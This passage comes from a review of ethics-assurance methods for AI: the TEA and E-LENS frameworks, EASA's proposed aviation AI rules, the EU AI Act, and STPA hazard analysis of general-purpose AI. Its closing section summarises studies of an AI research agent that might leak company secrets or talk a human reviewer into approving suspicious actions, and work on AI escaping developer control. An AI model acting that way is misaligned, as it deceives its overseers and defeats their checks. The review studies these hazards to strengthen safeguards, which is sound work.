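| Families with a pushchair | −1, −2 | −1, −1 | +1, 0 |
| Disabled people with a parking permit | −2, −2 | −2, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Over-60s with a free pass | +2, 0 | +2, 0 | +1, 0 |

Someone travelling alone would like a private two-seater, but a family of five would have to split up. The planners also consider jobs. Bus drivers do badly with every fleet, though less badly with Fleet B, while maintenance staff gain from all three.

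The council first rejects any fleet that breaks a limit. Fleet B averages 87 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre, so it would fail a national limit of 50 grams but meet a limit of 100. The council might also reject Fleet C if people travelling alone late at night could not choose who shares their shuttle. McDermid and colleagues assume that all three fleets pass this stage.

No fleet is at least as good as the others in every respect and better in some, so the council has no automatic choice. Fleet C does best on most measures, and the paper treats its slightly higher carbon footprint than Fleet A's as too small to matter. But Fleet C is bad for bus drivers, disabled people and those travelling alone, so the paper suggests changing the plan. The city could retrain the drivers, keep letting disabled people drive into the centre, and add some small cars to the shuttles. The paper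 does not score this revised fleet, so it doesn't show how the extra cars would affect its cost or safety.

Adding up the marks might look like a shortcut. Fleet A scores −5, Fleet B −3 and Fleet C +2, which agrees with the authors' preference. But this counts each group equally, whatever its size. Suppose that of every 100 passengers, 70 travel alone, 5 are in large families, 10 are with a pushchair, 5 have a disabled parking permit and 10 have a free pass. If each passenger counts equally instead, the totals are:

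Fleet A: 70 × 4 − 5 × 4 − 10 × 3 − 5 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 230

Fleet C: −70 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 10 × 1 − 5 × 1 + 10 × 1 = −45

Fleet B gets 115, so the order is reversed. Whether to count groups or people is an ethical choice, and so is treating a much longer wait for a wheelchair user as equal to a much more pleasant ride for someone else. McDermid and colleagues don't add the marks. They propose settling the matter through reflective equilibrium, but acknowledge they have not shown how that discussion would go.

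### The Turing Institute's method and a model of UK airspace

York supplies most of the argument in advance and asks people to fill it in, while the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, leaves more of it to the people affected. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) set out the original version of the institute's method, now called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA). A free online tool helps teams to draw the argument as a diagram. The top claim can be about fairness, explainability or some other goal. Burr and Leslie chose a simpler notation than York's so that people without training could take part. They want teams to revise the argument throughout a project because an audit at the end comes too late to change much.

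In one of their examples, a team claims that its model is fair because it trained the model under a mathematical fairness constraint, and presents the results as evidence. The argument lacks a reason to think that this constraint is the right measure of fairness. Burr and Leslie suggest adding that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after discussion. Minutes of the meeting could confirm that the group did so, but not that it chose well. *Fair by design* (2024), which discusses software that helps doctors make decisions, also treats meeting records as evidence that a diverse team took part in the design.

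The institute has tried TEA mostly on digital twins, which are computer models that receive data from the real things they represent. *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* (Burr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) includes case studies from the British Antarctic Survey and a project on models of patients' hearts and blood vessels. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example in aviation, a digital twin of UK airspace. The institute built the twin with the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, to train and test AI air traffic controllers without involving real aircraft.

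The top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for this use. The claims below it cover the data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the connection to the AI controllers. To test one claim, the team asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to invent traffic scenarios with 2 to 30 aircraft and checked whether they matched the instructions. After the team let it correct its mistakes, GPT-5 met every benchmark for scenarios in which aircraft stay clear of each other. To test another claim, the team compared simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s with real ones.

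This tests the method's structure well but hardly tests how it handles ethics. Keane and colleagues leave out ethics, safety, security and explainability, and say they do not yet claim to have assured even the twin's accuracy. That is reasonable for a research tool that controls no aircraft, but it means that the "ethical" part of TEA's name depends on the other projects.

### E-LENS

Zhou and Chen, at the University of Technology Sydney, start from STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method. They list ethical losses in its first step and keep most of the remaining steps. In their example, the loss is that an AI system can no longer explain its choices in a way that users understand:

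| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Explanations are wrong |
| Unethical action | The system gives a user a wrong explanation |
| Possible cause | The data used to generate explanations was not appropriate |
| Constraint | The system must not give wrong explanations |
| Requirement | The system displays a measure of how faithful each explanation is to the model's real reasons |

The E-LENS web platform turns the requirements into questions for the company that supplies the AI. Some questions require a written answer, and others use algorithms to measure properties such as fairness. An ethics expert reviews each answer, which is marked green if the expert is satisfied and red if not. A regulator can then ask the company to do more work.

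The steps from loss to requirement are clear, and this is probably the easiest of the methods for an engineer to follow. But many of the example requirements concern documents and displays, which a company can provide without improving its system. For example, a system that makes an unfair decision would still pass if it explained the decision faithfully.

Zhou and Chen tried the platform on software that shortlists job applicants. They describe the process and show the screens, but give no measurements of the software's fairness, no list of problems found and no comparison with another method. The trial shows that someone can use the platform, but provides little evidence about whether it makes recruitment more ethical.

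### Values with no common unit

The council in the fleet example has to compare tonnes of carbon dioxide, bus drivers' jobs and a wheelchair user's freedom to travel. Philosophers call values incommensurable if no common scale can measure them. Kaas and colleagues see the same difficulty in comparing a patient's health with a clinician's professional development, and say future work should address it with input from everyone affected.

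The paper's main reply is that people can make a reasoned choice without a common unit. This seems right, since people choose between jobs that differ in pay, interest and distance from home without converting everything into pounds. Safety engineers make similar choices when they decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, though they often put a price on a life to do so. A structured discussion can also find a third option that reduces the conflict, such as adding small cars to Fleet C.

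Another reply is to make some values non-negotiable. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates conditions based on rights, which no gain elsewhere can offset, from differences in performance, which people may trade off. If disabled people have a right to transport at least as good as today's, Fleets A and B are unacceptable however much everyone else likes them. PRAISE's rule that no group may bear risk without benefit works in a similar way. Such rules exclude some options, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a right and choose among the rest.

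None of the replies includes a way to settle disagreements that persist after months of discussion. Reflective equilibrium only describes where a successful discussion ends. An engineer who needs to finish an assurance case has no equivalent of a council's vote, and if the company's managers settle the matter, the case is no longer evidence that nobody could reasonably object.

### No agreed threshold

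Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to measure many of the quantities in their argument, such as psychological harm and constraints on autonomy, or what level of risk to tolerate for each. They propose recording the uncertainty in the tables so people can take it into account. They also hope real cases will lead to better measures.

Safety thresholds also involve judgement, including civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Keane and colleagues study accuracy, yet they set no pass mark for how closely simulated descents must match real ones, and they start by asking whether the two look similar. Lacking a threshold therefore does not by itself disqualify ethics assurance.

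Once regulators had chosen the aviation figure, though, engineers could count failures in service and check whether it was met. The Dora team had no comparable way to count undue constraints on a clinician's autonomy. Some ethical claims can be given a number, such as a maximum difference between groups of pedestrians in how often a car fails to detect them. For now, the objection still holds for many others, because two careful teams could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

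### The developer choosing the stakeholders

An argument about whether anyone could reasonably object depends on who "anyone" includes. The fleet example includes five groups of users and two of workers, but not the people who walk or cycle through the centre, although they would bear much of the risk from the vehicles. E-LENS lists seven groups, including suppliers, regulators and the people who use an AI system to make decisions, but not job applicants. Applicants would belong to the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of who depends on whom.

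The people who applied the argument in the four Dora workshops also wrote the paper, and some of them worked for the developer, Ufonia. They planned to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later. To their credit, the main problem they found was a risk to clinicians, an inconvenient result for a company that sells to hospitals. But a method should not have to rely on the developer's candour.

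Porter and colleagues recommend that the most vulnerable groups be adequately represented, and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion from serving the most powerful. Burr and Leslie want the people affected to help define the goal itself. Both are good safeguards if somebody insists on them. But the company may still choose the representatives and pay the ethicist, much as the Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser for the Nimrod safety case.

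It is also not obvious where to stop listing the people affected. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include the people who mine minerals for the car, the workers who label its training images, and people not yet born. They worry that leaving such people out to keep the work manageable could become "a form of wilful myopia". They do not say whom to include, and perhaps no general rule could. Giving an outsider the power to add groups to the list would help more than a longer template.

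### Weak ethics in a tidy diagram

A company could also fill in every box and use the result as publicity. Burr and Leslie raise this objection and call it "ethics washing". They reply that people can misuse almost any tool, but admit that this answer is unsatisfying. Their better answer is that an assurance case exposes its assumptions, so other people can challenge them. They want it to be a living document that the people affected can question, because a company does not earn trust by merely publishing its conclusions or overwhelming readers with paperwork.

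An ethical assurance argument has an advantage over a page of principles because it is open to challenge. A taxi drivers' union that read "taxi drivers: no significant loss" in a published table would know exactly what to dispute. But crews who had never heard of the Nimrod safety case got little benefit from it, and an ethics argument would likewise help the union only if the company published it and the union had the time and expertise to respond.

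Ethical failures may also be harder to expose than engineering failures. A crash forces people to reread the safety case, but if a robotaxi service slowly makes life worse for poorer residents, there may be no single event that forces anyone to explain the ethics case. PRAISE requires the company to keep monitoring benefits and harms, which would help if someone outside the company saw the results.

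Porter and colleagues say that PRAISE should provoke thought and never become a checklist. Kelly and Haddon-Cave said much the same about safety cases, but many companies still produced bad ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive could keep an oil platform shut by rejecting its safety case, but PRAISE gives nobody that power over a robotaxi service. A company that dislikes the conclusion of its ethics argument can ignore it and launch the service.

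## European aviation rules for AI and their ethics requirements, from 2020

EASA approves aircraft and their equipment for the European Union, and it can refuse to let a product into service even if the maker has argued that the product is ethical. Since 2021, EASA has used its guidance on machine learning to ask companies seeking approval to assess ethics as well as safety. In November 2025, it proposed rules based on that guidance.

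### From a roadmap to proposed rules

EASA's first AI roadmap, in 2020, defined AI as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human". The agency then worked out its technical guidance in a series of concept papers before it tried to write rules:

| Date | Document | Main step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | AI Roadmap 1.0 | Sets out the plan |
| December 2021 | First concept paper | Guidance for AI that assists people |
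| May 2023 | AI Roadmap 2.0 | Widens the plan to more kinds of AI |
| March 2024 | Concept paper, Issue 02 | Adds AI that works in a team with people |
| November 2025 | NPA 2025-07 | First proposed rules |
| June 2026 | Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds AI that operates with little or no human presence |

The first concept paper already had a section on ethics. The concept papers are guidance, but companies could not safely ignore them because EASA was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements that a regulator attaches to one product because the existing rules did not foresee one of its features.

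Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 contains EASA's "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that learn from data and assist or team with people, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it had deliberately limited how critical such a system may be at first, and that a system may not keep learning in service. A developer could still retrain the landing aid's network on the ground, but would have to document the new version and put it through a controlled change process.

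### The AI levels

EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has in relation to the person using it. The illustrations here are invented:

| Level | What the AI does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Software that counts birds near an airport for a yearly report |
| 1A | Helps a person take in information | A display that highlights nearby aircraft |
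| 1B | Helps a person decide | A tool that compares airports for an emergency landing |
| 2A | Cooperates: acts by itself on tasks agreed in advance, under a person's oversight | A system that steers along a taxi route while the pilot watches |
| 2B | Collaborates: shares a goal with a person, and the two can divide the work differently as events unfold | A system that handles the radio during an engine fire, then takes over navigation |
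| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | A cargo drone with an operator far away |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A cargo drone with no operator |

EASA adjusts the evidence it asks for to both the system's level of authority and the harm a failure could do, because a higher level doesn't always mean a higher risk. For example, a Level 1 display that misleads a pilot near the ground can kill people, whereas a Level 3 system that sorts luggage probably can't.

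Level 3 is the hardest to fit into the scheme because much of the guidance relies on a person who can notice mistakes. The June 2026 paper explores operations in which the human user may be "remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). In a discussion paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (2026), EASA suggests asking who remains responsible for a decision in that case, but doesn't answer it.

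The head of training at a Spanish flight school told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 and 3A before 2035, or for Level 3B before 2050. These dates are second-hand, and it would be odd for EASA to propose rules for Level 2 in 2025 if it were sure nobody could use them until 2035.

### Where the ethics questions come from

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. A year later it turned them into a checklist of questions for developers. The checklist was voluntary and covered every industry, so EASA adapted it to aviation.

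The agency decided that ordinary technical work would answer many of the questions, including all those on robustness and transparency. For the rest, the 2024 concept paper sets eight objectives. The first is to carry out an ethics-based assessment, and the other seven define what it should cover.

The objectives changed when they were written into the proposed rules. David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, presented the new wording during the consultation in his slides, *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. They list a general duty to assess ethical risks and three specific requirements: one on unfair bias, one on attachment and manipulation, and one on social acceptability.

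### Attachment, manipulation and over-reliance

Under the 2024 guidance, an applicant should ensure that a system "bears no risk" of creating over-reliance, attachment or addictive behaviour, or of manipulating its user. Attachment means an emotional bond. EASA uses "over-reliance" to mean reliance that leaves the user unable to oversee the system.

A "no risk" requirement is stricter than what EASA requires of an aircraft's wings. When automation is reliable, some people are nearly always tempted to stop checking it, so the landing aid could never meet the requirement if it were read literally. The applicant could not prove compliance either. Even if 300 pilots caught every planted error in a simulator, that result would not rule out an over-reliance rate of one pilot in 200.

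EASA expects more modest evidence, from tests of whether users can perform oversight. A simulator trial with planted errors would supply this and help prevent accidents, but it would provide little evidence about attachment. A pilot might grow fond of a talking assistant, catch all its mistakes, and still be miserable when the airline replaced it. Researchers would have to interview pilots over months of use to look for such attachment. It is debatable whether an aviation regulator should be concerned with it, since the harm is to the pilot's feelings and doesn't endanger a flight. It would become a safety matter if the pilot hesitated to switch the assistant off.

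The agency has since separated these concerns. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the agency has moved over-reliance to the human factors part of the framework, where engineers can treat it as a cause of accidents. Attachment, addiction and manipulation stay under ethics, but only for Level 2.

This is an improvement for over-reliance, but it is less obviously right for manipulation, because a Level 1 tool can also steer people. FOR-DEC AI, one of the ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026, is a cockpit system that helps crews compare their options during a decision. Ryan reports that its developer says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". But a tool that always put the cheapest airport first could influence a tired crew without deciding anything. Engineers could test for this by showing different crews the same options in different orders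 and comparing their choices.

### Privacy

For privacy, the 2024 guidance mostly relies on existing law. Applicants must comply with European and national data protection rules. They can show this with a record of the work or a data protection impact assessment, which identifies the risks to the people whose data a system uses and the measures to address those risks. Where appropriate, applicants also involve their data protection officer and consult the national authority.

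This covers harms that would not appear in accident statistics, such as an airline secretly using cockpit recordings to decide whom to dismiss. Such misuse can also affect safety indirectly, because aviation learns a great deal from crews who report their own mistakes, and crews may report less if they expect their data to count against them.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants more for them than the law provides. It told Halldale that companies should use pilots' data only with the pilots' specific collective consent, and never to punish them or for manufacturers' commercial gain. It also said pilots should share in the value of any system built on their data. Protection from punishment is more relevant to safety assurance than compensation, which is a matter for labour negotiations, because fear of punishment can discourage reporting.

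### Unfair bias

The wording on bias changed in a way that bears on what safety covers. In 2024, the applicant had to avoid unfair bias only to the extent that it could make the system perform worse or less safely. The version for the rules, as Waller presents it, drops that condition and requires the applicant to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias during operations.

Suppose a camera watches pilots for drowsiness. It wrongly reports an alert pilot as drowsy on one flight in 1,000, but on one flight in 100 if the pilot has a certain eye shape. Over 500 flights a year, a pilot with that eye shape would get about five false reports, while other pilots would get about one every two years. If the airline replaces anyone the camera reports, passengers are at no greater risk, but the pilots with five reports a year might lose their careers.

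The later wording covers this bias, whereas under the 2024 wording the applicant could have argued that the bias was outside the objective because it had no effect on safety. If the final rules keep the change, EASA would have gone from treating bias as a cause of accidents to treating it as a harm in its own right. A slide may also leave out a qualification in the legal text.

The suggested evidence has been too weak for either purpose. EASA proposed in 2024 that applicants raise their developers' awareness of bias, for example through a policy or procedures. Developers could attend every course and still not notice the camera's fault. Comparing its false reports for the two groups would reveal the fault quickly, because in 1,000 flights by each group the company could expect about one false report for the first and ten for the second, though somebody would still have to decide how large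 a difference is unfair.

### Effects on society and the environment

The 2024 objective on society requires only that the applicant make users aware that they are dealing with AI and whether it records personal data about them. A paragraph in the manual would be enough. This might help pilots check the system more carefully, but its main purpose seems to be honesty. The objective protects only users, so the applicant doesn't have to tell passengers or people living near the runway.

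EASA also encourages applicants to consider effects on jobs and democracy, but says that judging their answers is the responsibility of other European or national authorities.

The version for the rules is broader and vaguer. For Level 2 systems, the applicant must ensure that neither the system nor the plan for using it has "socially unacceptable characteristics", which Waller's slides don't define. An applicant could offer a survey, a public consultation or an argument like PRAISE, but would face the same difficulty in deciding whom to ask and how much agreement is enough. Engineers can't design to this requirement until EASA explains how it will judge compliance.

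Another objective concerns the environment, which the traditional definition of harm already covers. Applicants have to analyse a system's effects from development to disposal, including its energy use, noise and effects on human health. They should also consider rebound effects. For example, a landing aid might save fuel by preventing missed approaches but also attract more flights to small airfields. The applicant could estimate the increase from traffic records at airfields that had installed similar aids.

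### Loss of skill

Two objectives in the 2024 guidance concern people's skills. Applicants compare the new way of working with the old one, identify what people will need to learn, and plan training followed by mentoring on the job. They also assess which existing skills people could lose and provide practice to keep them. Trainers should then test whether people are still proficient. EASA expects more of this for Level 2B than for Level 2A.

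Loss of skill can clearly cause accidents, but fewer than one might expect. Suppose that pilots without an aid make a dangerous misjudgement on one approach in 100,000, and pilots with the aid on one in a million. The aid is unavailable on one approach in ten, and lack of practice has made pilots five times worse on those:

9/10 × 1/1,000,000 + 1/10 × 5/100,000 ≈ 1/170,000

The pilots have lost most of their skill at landing by eye, yet they make fewer dangerous misjudgements overall than before the aid. They would have to become about nine times worse before the loss of skill made flying more dangerous. An applicant could therefore concede that the deskilling is severe and still show that it is acceptable on safety grounds.

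A pilot who has spent years learning to land by eye might still object, because they may value the skill for itself or need it for their next job. A safety assessment does not count either reason. It is also uncomfortable that nearly all remaining misjudgements would happen on approaches where the aid is unavailable, and passengers cannot choose to avoid those approaches.

The ethics requirements that Waller lists for the rules don't mention skills, and the companion slides appear to move at least part of this subject to human factors. Specialists in that field know how to design training and test proficiency, so the means of preventing accidents belong there. But the move makes it less likely that anyone will count a lost skill as a harm to the person who had it.

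### What aviation professionals told EASA

EASA also asked people in the industry what they thought. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports the answers of 231 aviation professionals to a three-week online survey that closed in January 2024. They read eight invented scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each on a scale from 1 to 7. The score for each scenario is the average of the three. For six of the scenarios, the survey also asked whether regulation was needed:

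| Scenario | Score | Want regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI allocates airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 | 81% |
| A controller works in a team with AI | 4.71 | 98% |
| AI assigns crew to flights, using personal data | 4.56 | 83% |
| AI can break off a landing by itself | 4.46 | Not asked |
| AI recognises speech in radio messages | 4.43 | 88% |
| AI helps to decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly | 4.36 | Not asked |
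| AI monitors a pilot's body to judge workload | 4.18 | 93% |
| AI takes over a controller's work, and skills fade | Lowest of all (comfort 3.62) | 89% |

The average over all the scenarios was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. This figure combines comfort (4.58), acceptance (4.34) and trust (4.28), though people sometimes quote it as the level of acceptance alone.

Respondents disliked the deskilling scenario because they feared accidents. They were sure that controllers would lose their skills without practice and then be unable to recover the situation by hand if the AI failed. They objected to the monitoring of pilots' bodies mostly for other reasons, such as intrusion and threats to their careers, and this scenario drew almost a quarter of the 2,395 reasons and comments that EASA collected. They were most comfortable with the terminal scenario, although its AI might harm companies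 by treating some airlines unfairly.

Only 6% of the reasons for rejecting AI were classified as fears for aviation safety, compared with 28% for harm to the people using it. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because another 30% concerned the AI itself, including how well it performs, and poor performance can cause crashes.

The report also stresses that 171 of the 231 people (74%) rejected at least one scenario. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because each person had eight chances to object. If people had rejected each scenario independently with only a 16% probability, about 75% would have rejected at least one.

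The sample is a bigger limitation because EASA recruited people through its own AI community and online channels. Three quarters worked directly with AI, 81% were men, and most had long careers. They may know more about AI than a typical pilot or mechanic, and have more to gain from it. In every scenario where EASA asked about supervision, more than half of respondents said EASA should be the main supervising authority, but they already followed its work closely enough to answer its survey. EASA planned a second survey, of the general public.

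Comfort and trust are different from ethical acceptability, although the survey report calls their average an "ethics-based assessment". People can feel comfortable with a system that treats others badly, or trust a system too much. The survey is useful for finding objections that engineers overlooked, but it can't show whether a system is ethically acceptable.

### The EU AI Act and its postponement

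The ethics requirements have a legal basis in the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Some of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems go well beyond preventing injury. According to the passages Waller quotes, developers have to consider risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" and examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. This probably explains why the later wording on bias no longer mentions safety. The Act also calls for the people overseeing an AI system to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

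These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards such rules. EASA would oversee a company that makes a landing aid, and can combine the requirements with its existing safety standards.

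In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which got final approval from the member states' governments in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

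The delay has little direct effect on cockpit equipment, because the duties were always going to come through aviation rules. It gives EASA more time to finish those rules but reduces the pressure to do so.

The delay matters more for AI that manages aviation workers. The Act lists systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that evaluate their performance. This would probably include software that assigns crew to flights based on their family lives and social habits, as in the survey. The duties for these systems apply directly to airlines and their suppliers, and were due to start in August 2026 but have been postponed by 16 months. The postponement therefore mostly delays protection against unfair treatment, and has less effect on protection against crashes.

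The Omnibus moved factory and warehouse machines closer to aviation's arrangement by taking them out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that, in the meantime, technical standards can't create protections that legislation does not guarantee. The objection has some force in aviation too, where applicants are still working from guidance. But the gap is smaller there, because EASA has to approve a cockpit system before anyone can use it and can attach special conditions.

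### Pilots and opaque systems

The ECA thinks EASA's approach concedes too much to AI. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority where safety is at stake. That position is hard to reconcile with Level 2, in which the AI acts by itself under human oversight.

The ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. These are systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people can't understand or track. Investigators need to find out why a system failed, and the ECA sees no reason to accept less understanding of a system just because it is called AI.

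Pilots have an interest in limiting what machines may do, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument's weakness is that understanding comes in degrees. Engineers can record every image the landing aid's network receives and every number it calculates, and still not be able to say in ordinary words why it put a runway's corner in the wrong place. A strict ban would exclude nearly all neural networks, including some that might make flying safer. EASA instead wants explanations that fit the situation. A pilot two minutes from landing needs to know whether to trust the guidance now, whereas an investigator needs the recordings. This is more workable, but EASA could then approve a network whose errors nobody can fully explain, if other evidence showed that the errors were rare and that pilots would catch them.

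### The American roadmap

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It covers only how to assure that AI is safe and how to use AI to make aviation safer, and has no counterpart to EASA's ethics-based assessment. The biased drowsiness camera would concern the FAA if it let a tired pilot fly or led crews to ignore its warnings, but if it only damaged careers, the remedy would have to come from employment law.

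The roadmap also warns against personification, or talking about AI as though it were a person. The FAA wants people to treat AI as a tool, and responsibility to stay with those who design and use it. EASA's terms do not fit this advice well, since it writes of "human-AI teaming" and once defined AI by its resemblance to human performance. A pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may assume that it will tell them when it is unsure. EASA's rule against attachment addresses a related danger, and its survey respondents also wanted to be able to regard AI as merely a machine.

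The FAA and EASA are closer on engineering. The FAA distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterwards, and wants to start with low-risk uses. EASA's first proposal makes the same distinction and also limits how critical a system may be.

The narrower American plan gives engineers fewer undefined terms. EASA has less freedom to leave ethics out, because European law requires the Commission to consider fundamental rights. Neither approach has yet been tested on many products.

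### Where the proposal stands

Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. According to Ryan, EASA had not yet responded to them in September. As of early December, this was the latest published account of the proposal's progress. Comments on the third concept paper closed on 12 August.

EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The terms of reference list regulations on pilots' and controllers' licences, air traffic management, drones, airports and ground handling, among others. Each regulation will have to specify who does the ethics-based assessment and who checks it, which may differ between a manufacturer of cockpit displays and an airport that buys software to allocate its terminals. Until those rules exist, the maker of a landing aid has to address ethics only as far as EASA's conditions for that product require.

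## Aerospace methods applied to general-purpose AI, from 2022

A landing aid does one task, so a regulator can assess how well it does that task in a particular cockpit. The AI most people use is a general-purpose model that can draft a letter, write software or summarise a medical record. Since 2022, researchers have tried aerospace safety methods on such models and on other AI outside aviation.

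### Dobbe's argument for system safety

In a 2022 chapter, Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued that people trying to govern AI were ignoring decades of lessons from system safety. The chapter applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI. The first is that a reliable component does not make a safe system, and one of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts crime.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but the police make 20 patrols a week in one and 10 in the other. If each patrol records one offence, the records show twice as much crime in the first. A model trained on these records sends two thirds of the patrols there. The next records then show the same split, so engineers who test the model against them will find it accurate. Dobbe therefore wants analysts to include the police and the origin of the data in the system they examine.

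Another lesson is to assume the AI will fail and plan for it. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, with the help of software that rated people's risk. Some families lost their homes, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe argues that the system had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and that analysts would naturally have found the hazard if there had been one.

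*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, including Dobbe, 2026) applies STPA to a Dutch welfare tool that is still in use. Caseworkers consult the tool when they decide who can receive benefits. It follows rules that people wrote from the law and does not learn. Eight people from a city government, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups helped to map the system. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including wrongly refused benefits, declining performance and people being unable to contest a decision. An experienced welfare lawyer might have listed the same three, so the findings are better evidence that the register lacks detail than that STPA is effective. No benefit claimants took part, although ombudsmen and campaigners often speak for them.

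### Image generators, sepsis alerts and insulin pumps

Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University, with several groups of co-authors, has done the most sustained work on the subject. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers introduced STPA and failure mode analysis for about five minutes each, then asked for first impressions.

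The interviewees liked the structure of the two methods because their own methods varied from project to project. But they wondered how either would work for a model with no defined use, or with many. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". The interviewees formed their opinions in a few minutes, so these are weak evidence about the methods but better evidence about the obstacles, which they knew from their own jobs.

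In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried both methods on text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such models. Each method revealed 22 possible problems in the preparation of training data. Twelve of those from failure mode analysis had clear social or ethical consequences.

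One problem new to the researchers was that a filter meant to remove foreign languages could also remove recent English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. The model might then misinterpret words used by artists from those groups. Both methods revealed this, but only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, and none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

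Failure mode analysis also ranks problems. Analysts score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply. Suppose they give a filter that lets through a fake sexual image of a real person 9, 2 and 5, and give slow picture generation 2, 9 and 5:

9 × 2 × 5 = 90

2 × 9 × 5 = 90

The two problems get the same score, although few people would consider them equally bad. A car maker has the same trouble when it compares a rare crash with a frequent rattle, but it can at least check its likelihood scores against repair records.

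Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, moved on to three different kinds of AI. They listed losses that a traditional safety analysis would count, along with poor performance and social harm:

| System | Traditional safety losses | Performance losses | Social losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for premature babies | Death or injury | Time, the doctor's reputation | Privacy |
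| Automatic insulin dosing | Death or injury | Efficiency, money | Comfort and autonomy |
| Picture generator for storyboards | None | Efficiency, quality, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

The sepsis warning is supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow it, the warning controls them, even though nobody has changed the software. An analyst who drew the control structure from the manual would miss this change.

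Rismani and colleagues also found hazards that arise when a model's abilities change, for example when a company retrains it and the safeguards no longer match what it can do. They call this kind of hazard unique to AI. Programmers of ordinary software usually know which functions they have added, but a retrained model may gain abilities that nobody asked for. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and experts and co-authors checked them. The analyses show that STPA can be applied to AI, but they do not measure how many hazards it misses.

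### AI agents inside AI companies

More recent studies look at AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) considers an agent that does research inside an AI company, where other software and people check its work. The agent might try to leak the company's secrets. Tomek Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement, so Mylius could look for causes of failure that the sketch left out.

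Several of these causes have little to do with the model. Managers might delay a shutdown because they want the research finished, and the security staff might lack the authority to overrule them. A human reviewer might let the agent talk them into approving something suspicious. A safeguard might fail because of an ordinary bug, with nobody checking whether it had worked. Korbak's group did not intend its sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and the paper examines only one of 18 hazards in detail.

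Mylius answers the complaint that STPA takes too long with an example from Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of a service. By Google's own estimate, fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, which would be a large benefit for so little work.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STAMP to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Some writers use "loss of control" for a powerful AI suddenly escaping its developers, and others for a society slowly coming to depend on AI. STAMP treats every accident as a loss of control over some process, so it can cover both meanings. Barrett and colleagues examine how the characteristics of AI could make each part of a control loop fail. Their main product is a set of prompts for analysts, which they demonstrate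 on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

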